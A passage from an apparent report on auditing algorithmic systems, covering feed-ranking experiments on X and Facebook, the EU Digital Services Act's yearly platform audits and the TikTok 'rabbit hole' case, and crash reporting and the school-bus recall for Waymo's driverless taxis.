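On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimated effect of switching off was +0.02, and its P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes the −0.12 expected from a full reversal. A small sample can't explain the lack of an effect from switching off, because that group was three times as large as the other.

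Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they then switched it off, they would still see posts by the activists they had followed, because a chronological feed consists of posts by the accounts a user follows. After seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

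This could also explain why deactivation studies, in which people leave a platform, have sometimes found political effects when studies of chronological feeds have not. Deactivation removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment which found that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization.

The study's weakness is that different people made the two switches. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently. No group switched the algorithm on and then off again. An auditor who wants to know whether a harm outlasts its cause should insist on that design, because it would test persistence directly.

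### Reranking the feed in the browser

Switching a whole algorithm changes many things at once, including the number of jokes and activists in a feed, so a designer can't tell from the result which part to fix. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one factor. They wrote a browser extension that intercepts a user's X feed, sends it to a server for reordering, and displays the result about three seconds later. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, praised the method because it doesn't need the platform's cooperation.

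A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The system treated a post as polarizing if it expressed at least four of them. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved polarizing posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each of the two groups had its own control group. 1,256 people completed the study in the summer of 2024.

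Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer polarizing posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The 2.1-degree estimate was barely significant, with an interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Most participants had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

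Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on feelings towards the parties on the same platform. This is compatible with the result of Piccardi and colleagues, who removed about 91% of one hostile type of post from feeds that were at least 5% political, in the months before a presidential election. Changing feeds alters a person's exposure to such posts much less.

Piccardi and colleagues compare their effect to about three years of change in American polarization. This comparison indicates the effect's size but not how long it lasted, because they took their last measurement one day after the study. Some effects may have been brief. In surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer polarizing posts reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the study found no significant difference in emotions.

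A later, longer experiment used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, or 0.03 standard deviations. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes this effect as small but important, and says it compares well with that of Piccardi and colleagues. The rankings and platforms differed between the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't test whether the earlier effect fades. But if small daily effects simply added up, six months ought to have produced a much larger effect.

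Browser extensions also limit who can take part in a study. Piccardi and colleagues could study only people who used X on a computer, and many recruits dropped out because they had the wrong device or browser. An auditor studying teenagers who scroll on phones would need another method.

### From individual users to a whole population

Each method isolates one cause by keeping something else the same.

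| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Matched accounts | One action or setting | The rest of the script |
| Counterfactual bots | Who chooses the next video | The viewing history up to that point |
| Switching feeds | The participant's whole ranking system | Other users' feeds |
| Browser reranking | The position or number of one type of post | Other users' feeds and the platform's own ranking |

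None of these methods changes the feeds of people outside the study. This is deliberate in studies with simulated accounts. Mosnar and colleagues kept the number of bots low so that their views and likes would not affect the platform. Because experiments on people change only the participants' feeds, their results may not predict what would happen if a company changed the feed for all its users.

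Suppose that a person's opinion shifts by

a × t + b × s

where t is 1 if the person's own feed has changed and 0 if not, and s is the share of the people they follow whose feeds have changed. In a small experiment s is close to zero for everybody, so comparing the groups gives a. If the company changes every feed, both t and s equal 1 and the shift is a + b. With a = 0 and b = 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would find nothing, and the change would still move the whole population by 0.2.

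There are good reasons to think b is not zero. In the Meta experiment, as Iyer explains, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, and who presumably passed on some of what the ranking had shown them. Ranking also affects what people write, including posts that appear in chronological feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that Guess and colleagues' design leaves out such "general equilibrium" effects, in which users produce more of the posts that an algorithm rewards.

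A larger experiment does not solve this problem by itself. Twitter (now X) kept a control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to show that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. This is strong evidence about what the algorithm promoted, but politicians could see which tweets did well on ranked feeds, so ranking may also have influenced the tweets that the control group read.

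Researchers could instead assign whole groups of connected users to one feed or the other, so that most of a participant's friends have the same feed. Iyer mentions a similar design. It would need the platform's cooperation, and few groups on a large network are cut off from the rest.

The effect on the whole system can also be estimated from data. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed consistently reduces how far the political debate splits into separate camps. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in individuals' polarization, and the paper attributes the contrast to its study of the system as a whole. The two measures are different, since people can mix more without liking each other better. The effect on engagement was less stable. In about a third of the months analysed, the chronological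 feed increased engagement, the opposite of what Guess and colleagues found, and a seven-week experiment could easily fall within such a period.

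## Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Researchers who test a feed from outside have to script accounts, recruit volunteers or persuade the platform to cooperate. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to hire an independent auditor every year and to give that auditor access to all relevant data. Auditors completed two rounds of reports in 2024 and 2025, and platforms were still publishing the third in December 2026.

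### The chain of duties

The strictest DSA rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the rules against them.

| Provision | Duty |
|---|---|
| Article 34 | The platform assesses the systemic risks of its service, including how its recommender system influences them |
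| Article 35 | The platform reduces those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| Article 37 | An independent auditor checks at least once a year whether the platform complies |
| Delegated Regulation 2024/436 | The auditor states the criteria for each obligation, gathers evidence, and runs tests where reasonable doubts remain |
| Article 40 | The platform gives qualified researchers access to data, including data it does not publish |

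*Systemic risks* arise from how a service is built and used (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*). They include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors and users' well-being. Under Article 34, for example, TikTok has to consider whether its recommender could lead a teenager into a long run of dieting videos. If it could, Article 35 requires TikTok to reduce that risk effectively. The auditor checks both steps. If the audit opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend how to comply, and the platform must publish a response.

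Article 40 could help outsiders most in studying interaction effects, because a platform's logs record what real users saw and in what order. The Commission adopted detailed rules for data access in July 2025, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in *Compact*, a magazine published by the accounting firm KPMG. Researchers at recognised institutions can now apply for unpublished data.

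These duties also extend to the chatbot ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the risk assessments and audits will cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users.

### An accounting standard applied to a feed

Accounting firms carried out most of the first audits, using methods from their own field. They worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of past financial statements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's five techniques. An auditor can inspect documents, settings or code samples; observe someone carrying out a procedure; question people who know the system; ask third parties for confirmation; or independently repeat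 a procedure.

These techniques check that a control exists and works on the day of the examination. That is reasonable for a company's accounts, because payment software that requires two signatures today will still require them tomorrow unless someone changes it. A recommender system, by contrast, responds to each user's growing history, and its operator keeps retraining it.

An auditor who compares a user's feed only just before and just after the user presses "not interested" can miss a later rebound. Suppose pressing the button cuts the share of sad videos from 40% to 10%, so the auditor concludes that it works. If the odds of a sad video then grow by a factor of 1.2 per session, as in the hypothetical feed described earlier, they rise from 0.11 to 0.69 in ten sessions, and the share reaches 41%.

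When KPMG audited TikTok, it could not determine whether users' choices had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period, because it did not have enough evidence about all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues consider this limit inherent in traditional auditing. That may be too strong, since an auditor could repeat the same test every week, although this would involve much more than checking that a button exists.

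### What the first auditors left out

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel describes gaps in coverage as the most striking weakness. Ernst & Young (EY) gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped six in its audit of TikTok. The provisions left out of each audit included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. EY explained that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might hold significant contrary evidence.

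Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation, and these are presumably the ones where a second opinion is most useful, though an auditor has some reason to be cautious about contradicting a regulator that may know more. Holznagel also considers whether confidentiality or a lack of cooperation could justify the gaps. But the DSA lets platforms redact confidential parts of the published report, and EY wrote that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully.

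Where auditors did reach a conclusion, they often had no standard of their own. EY copied the wording of the law under *audit criteria* and added Meta's definitions where they existed. Its contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Meta starts with a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient, but EY did not question any of Meta's definitions in its report.

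The delegated regulation contributes to this problem by requiring auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the company's own benchmarks. Holznagel reads this as permission to use the company's units of measurement, but not its view of what the law requires. An auditor who adopted that view would check only whether the company follows its own rules.

The auditors also did little testing. For one obligation, EY inspected a submission through Facebook's form for reporting illegal content and saw that a confirmation arrived. If the form failed one time in ten, a single submission would miss the fault 90% of the time. EY raised no concern about Facebook's option to turn off profiling, although campaigners had complained that the setting did not persist, which a tester can check only by returning to the app later.

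The auditors limited their work most on algorithms. EY stated in its YouTube report that it expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, which Holznagel regards as a reason to examine them. The delegated regulation requires tests only where an auditor has "reasonable doubts", but researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already given ample reason for doubt about recommender systems.

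A disclaimer is still better than an assurance the auditor cannot support. A reader who sees "positive" beside a risk-assessment duty may think the auditor judged the feed itself, when the auditor mainly checked that the company had a documented procedure for assessing risks.

### Same law, different tests

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors had handled the same three obligations in four reports from the first round.

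| Question | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users change their recommendations? | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Lacked the evidence to say for the whole period |
| Does the platform know who is a minor? | Reported "reasonable accuracy" without giving figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion because of the Commission's investigation |
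| Does it keep sensitive data out of ad targeting? | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on a contract that made others responsible for the data | Checked that the system blocked banned keywords |

YouTube and Meta received positive conclusions on these points, while TikTok received negative ones where KPMG acknowledged that it could not verify something. A more careful auditor is more likely to find reasons for doubt, so a platform can receive worse conclusions because its auditor was more thorough. This comparison covers only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

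The same pattern appears outside recommender systems. All eight platforms in the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* passed their audits on the duty to let influencers declare paid content, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and varied in rigour.

Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, considers EY's before-and-after check on YouTube the most robust of the methods for testing users' control over recommendations, and suggests that other auditors adopt it. The check is certainly better than confirming that a menu exists, but it would miss a setting whose effect fades over time. EY also did not publish how large the effect on YouTube was.

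Checking a platform's explanations against its documents has a further weakness, because both come from the company. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues describe, TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who saw that the explanation matched TikTok's description of its recommender might have concluded that TikTok was being transparent. The researchers could show that the explanation was false because they controlled what the accounts did. By the time Solarova and colleagues wrote up their comparison of audits, TikTok's explanation feature had disappeared, so nobody could repeat the check.

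### X's critical auditor

In the first audit of X, by contrast, FTI Consulting, which is not one of the large accounting firms, assessed X's handling of systemic risk even though the Commission had opened an investigation into it. FTI reported seeing no evidence that X had assessed its risks "in a robust and effective way". To check whether X's terms and conditions were clear, as the law requires, FTI ran readability tests and published the benchmark it used.

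Chapman notes that FTI's planned "substantive testing" of the recommender did not go ahead for lack of the necessary audit resources. The number of problems FTI found may also mean that X complied less well than other platforms. But the audit shows that an auditor does not have to stay silent while the Commission investigates.

X then hired a different firm, BDO, for its second audit. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, argues that X did this instead of working towards FTI's recommendations. Companies change auditors for many reasons, so the change alone does not show that BDO was more lenient. However, it reveals a weakness in Article 37, which requires an independent auditor but lets the platform choose and pay one. An auditor who expects to lose a client after a critical report has a reason to write a milder one.

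Solarova and colleagues mention several alternatives, including publicly funded audit bodies and compulsory rotation between firms. Rotation would help only if the platform had no say in its timing. If every platform had to change auditor after, say, three years, no firm could keep the work longer by pleasing its client. X is free to change auditor after one critical report, which gives its auditor a reason to please it.

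### Did later rounds improve?

Compact reports that the share of negative audit opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the share of fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The rest were positive with comments. Of the 21 platforms whose reports were available, 19 still had at least one negative opinion. The magazine describes the change as a measurable improvement in compliance.

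KPMG has an interest in that conclusion because it audits platforms under the DSA. The percentages also depend on which firm audits each platform and which criteria it uses, and four platforms were new to the second round. The three categories add up to 100% in both years, so obligations on which auditors declined to give an opinion have no separate category. These figures therefore don't show whether the gaps shrank.

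Auditors and regulators also seem to have focused on different areas. In a separate benchmark of the second round, KPMG found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation rules, such as those on handling users' complaints. The Commission's requests for information focused mainly on systemic risk, followed by recommender systems.

The risk assessments changed less than one would expect from the audit scores. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, found that the second round of assessments contained no baseline figures, no measures of how varied users' feeds were, and no comparison with what would have happened without a safeguard. They describe the round as a consolidation of existing practice, with little sign of learning.

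Audit reports are also published late. EY finished its second set of reports on Google's services, covering 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025, on 27 August 2025. Platforms published that round around the end of November. The reports therefore described systems as they were six to eighteen months earlier, a long time for a recommender that its operator changes continually.

The third round is incomplete, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) identifies one improvement. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Although the guidelines are not binding, they give auditors a benchmark that the companies did not write. FTI, now auditing Pornhub, rejected the site's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second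 year running. Pornhub has still not introduced the checks, so even a critical auditor needs a regulator to act on the findings.

Other disclosures are hard to use. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it is unclear how many AI-generated videos the platform carried in total, so nobody can work out how many went unlabelled. The available reports are not yet enough to determine whether auditors are now testing recommender systems over time.

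### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor effectively reduced the risk that its "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* attributes this risk to the feed's design, which recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. Articles 34 and 35 require TikTok to assess and reduce such risks, but KPMG had given no opinion on these duties in TikTok's first audit.

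TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes its final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

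The Commission based its case on the feed's effects over time. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators examined about 20,000 videos and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials said that such videos could look harmless one at a time but become damaging through repetition. The hypothetical feed in which every video passed review causes harm in the same way.

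Investigators also obtained internal documents and data, but an official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. According to the Commission, TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed do not work, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the button stops working because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's request to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on what users say they want, and test the algorithm regularly.

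Outsiders cannot yet check these results because officials have kept their test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. This is sensible while officials are examining other companies, but it leaves the public to choose between the Commission's description and TikTok's denial. The earlier repeat audits of TikTok also found that watching a video for longer was the strongest signal, which fits the Commission's account, though the effect in those audits was small.

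### What removal figures leave out

TikTok had recognised the problem in its 2025 risk assessment. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, writes that the company used the term "Concentrated Content" for similar videos that are each permitted but may harm people through repetition. Its main safeguard is a set of dispersion models, which are meant to avoid recommending a series of such videos. TikTok does not publish how many similar videos in a row the models allow, and states only that it adjusts its tolerance for risk "based on the latest information".

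TikTok rated the risk from online engagement as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. These ratings cover a group of risks, including dangerous challenges and excessive use, so they do not isolate the risk from repeated exposure. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges.

Isola points out that removals cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows rather than those it removes. TikTok could remove every forbidden video within a minute and still show someone a fifth permitted video about losing weight. TikTok also reports how many people adopt its user controls, but this number does not show what happened to their feeds afterwards.

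Even a count of permitted videos would reveal rabbit holes only if auditors also knew who saw them. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 100 videos, and 3,000 of the total views are of videos about body image. Everyone might see three such videos, or 50 people might see 60 each while the other 950 see none. Only the second case involves rabbit holes, though the total views and the number of removals are the same in both.

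An auditor has to measure sequences of videos to tell these feeds apart. Isola sees a need to know how often similar videos follow a first viewing, whether they become more extreme, and whether the sequence keeps people watching. The Commission's complaints and the gaps that Liberties and EPD found suggest other things to measure.

| Measure | What the auditor would record |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The share of the next 100 videos on the same theme after a user watches one |
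| Length | How many similar videos appear in one session, and for how many days this continues |
| Escalation | Whether later videos on the theme are more extreme than earlier ones |
| Extra viewing | Whether sessions last longer when the feed becomes repetitive |
| Recovery | How long the theme stays rare after a user presses "not interested" |
| Concentration | The share of users for whom one sensitive theme exceeds a set part of the feed |
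| Effect of the safeguard | The difference in each of these measures with and without dispersion |

Simulated accounts can supply most of these numbers, but measuring concentration requires logs from real users, which researchers might obtain under Article 40. The last measure requires a comparison group, and TikTok appears to have had one. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the death of a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Withholding these changes from so many people is hard to defend. The control group also gave the company a way to find out how well the changes worked, and an auditor with access to all relevant data could ask for the results.

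None of these measures would show by itself that a feed made someone ill, but Article 34 requires the platform to assess a risk without waiting for proof that a particular user was harmed. A company that has never measured repetition has little basis for rating the risk from it as medium.

### Adding behavioural tests without fixing every method

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated accounts to the yearly audits. Traditional methods would still cover what these accounts cannot reveal, such as staffing, security and complaint handling. In their example, an auditor checks compliance with the ban on showing minors ads based on profiling. The auditor would create some accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and others with stated ages of 18 to 25, give both groups the same interests, and run them for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the younger accounts did not see significantly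 fewer ads that matched their interests, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

The test improves on a single inspection by running longer, but its rule for interpreting the result is wrong. If a platform profiles nobody and 5% of its ads are about beauty, teenagers and adults who like beauty videos will both see about 5% beauty ads, and the auditor will wrongly accuse the platform of profiling. It would be better to compare teenage accounts that watch beauty videos with teenage accounts that watch gaming videos. If the beauty fans get more beauty ads, the platform is probably using their viewing history, although the auditor would have to check that it wasn't just matching each ad to the video beside it.

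Behavioural tests also have practical problems. Each platform needs its own software, and scripted users are much simpler than real ones. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that such audits are still hard to replicate, as the repeat audits of TikTok showed. They expect further research to help, but auditors with a yearly deadline need methods they can use now.

Commentators also disagree about how much the law should prescribe. Chapman wants common definitions of key terms and minimum standards for data and evidence, because without them a result depends on which firm did the audit. But he also thinks early variation lets regulators see which methods work, and that not every term needs a standard definition. Holznagel is more comfortable with auditors reaching different conclusions, as courts do, provided each interprets the law and explains its interpretation. Solarova and colleagues warn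 that rigid standards might not suit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms.

A platform can prepare more easily for a test that never changes, so the Commission keeps its methods secret. Yet if every auditor invents a new test each year, nobody can tell whether a feed has improved. Auditors could repeat a few published measures every year, such as the share of similar videos after a first viewing, but choose new themes and new behaviour for the test accounts. The results would then show whether the platform did well only on the themes it already knew about.

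## Driverless taxis: counting crashes against miles driven

Road safety agencies have an obvious event to count, the crash, while auditors of social media feeds have yet to agree on what to count. American law requires companies to report serious crashes within days. A driverless taxi runs on a learned policy that predicts what other road users will do and decides how to steer and brake. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, drives more driverless miles than any other company in the United States and had recorded more than 270 million by the end of June 2026.

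### What companies must report, and how fast

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to a long list of named manufacturers and operators, and covers both automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays responsible.

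Companies must report a crash if the system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The 30-second margin stops companies from leaving out crashes in which the system handed control back to a driver just before impact.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within five days | Within five days |
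| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report on this ground alone |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

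The 2025 amendment relaxed the order, which had given companies one day to report the most serious crashes. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes the basic structure as unchanged but some duties as significantly lighter. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that underreport. In 2026 NHTSA sought comments on extending the data collection, and its supporting statement defends the 2025 changes as reducing the burden on companies and focusing on critical information. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* describes an older plan to turn the order into a permanent rule, but no such rule has replaced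 it.

The longer deadline does not necessarily delay an investigation. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later.

The order's more serious gaps are that it does not require companies to report how many miles they drive, or to report dangerous driving that causes no crash.

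### Miles and a fair comparison

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which an auditor counts events. Without it, a rising crash count can hide a falling crash rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the United States had about 9.4 incidents of injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The miles they drove grew by a factor of 3.3 over the same period, so the number of incidents almost doubled while the rate fell by more than 40%.

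The mileage behind that estimate is partly guesswork. The paper interpolated between milestones that Waymo had publicised to get about 170 million miles by December 2025, then divided this by Waymo's share of all automated driving to estimate the total. One source put the share at 49%, which gives about 350 million miles, and another put it at 68%, which gives about 250 million.

A crash rate also needs a comparable human baseline. Human drivers leave many small collisions unreported, while Waymo must report them. National averages also include motorways and country roads that driverless taxis seldom use. Waymo therefore counts its crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA and compares them with human crash rates on surface streets in the same cities, adjusted for where its cars drove. The release notes from Waymo (2025) list downloadable files with the miles driven in each place and an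 identifier for each crash. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's records but have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

Waymo's latest comparison covers Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. It counts every crash, regardless of fault. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and the approximate counts below are calculated from those two figures. The intervals are rough and treat the human rate as exactly known.

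| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |

Although there were only three serious crashes, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A biased baseline would be a bigger worry, but Waymo also does better when measured by other methods. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids.

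The result depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. An operator could publish only the more favourable figure.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four markets, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The combined figure doesn't show that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human one. Waymo had presumably driven few miles there by 2024, so chance could account for much of the difference.

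Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The first objection limits where the results apply, so a company that moved its cars to snowy mountain roads would need a new comparison. The second is mostly statistical, because estimating the rate of rare crashes takes many miles of driving.

### How many miles would show that deaths are rare?

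Suppose that a car has a chance p of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = 3.0 and p = 3/n

After n miles without a death, an auditor can rule out death rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car is no worse, the auditor needs at least 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000), or about 275 million, miles without a death.

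A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. If one fatal crash occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n and the necessary distance to 435 million miles. With two, the distance is about 580 million miles. Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of the distance needed even with no fatal crashes, and its cars have been in at least one, counting crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

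The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. In the four cities where it has driven longest, it added about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 15 million a month. At that pace, one version would need about 18 months to accumulate 275 million miles, and Waymo would update it long before then. Auditors who want to know whether the latest update is safe therefore have to count more common events, such as airbag deployments, and assume that a version with fewer of them will also have fewer deaths.

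### How Waymo's cars came to pass stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. American drivers must generally stop for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. The cars hit no one on these occasions, so the Standing General Order did not require a report.

A video from Atlanta brought the problem to NHTSA's attention. It showed a Waymo car coming out of a side street and turning left around a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the investigation on 17 October, cites "media reports" as the prompt. The news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to search footage from its bus cameras. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least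 20 times* quotes a district police official as saying that the bus drivers had not reported any of the incidents.

Waymo had also noticed the problem. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* to NHTSA (2025), Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when its monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. In October its engineers looked into a rise in such events and traced the fault to a software release of 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September.

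Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no problem with school buses until the August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on. OpenAI's GPT-4o update also went wrong through a combination of changes.

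Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company planned a recall, and on 10 December it filed one for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it declined a request to suspend service in the school district, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

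There was already reason to doubt that one fix would be enough. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September, but Austin's videos showed about 20 passes, going back to the first week of school in August. Most cars did not yet have the faulty release then, so at least some of those early passes probably had another cause.

### Did the repair work?

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove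 past the bus's extended stop arms.

This car might have passed a test of the driving software alone, since it had stopped and asked a question. The fault lay in how the software, the question and the person who answered it worked together, so an auditor needs to test them together. The human baseline here is poor, and five human drivers also drove past the same bus.

Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB added another from 25 March to its investigation. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. NHTSA states in its summary that most of the incidents it had identified happened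 after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

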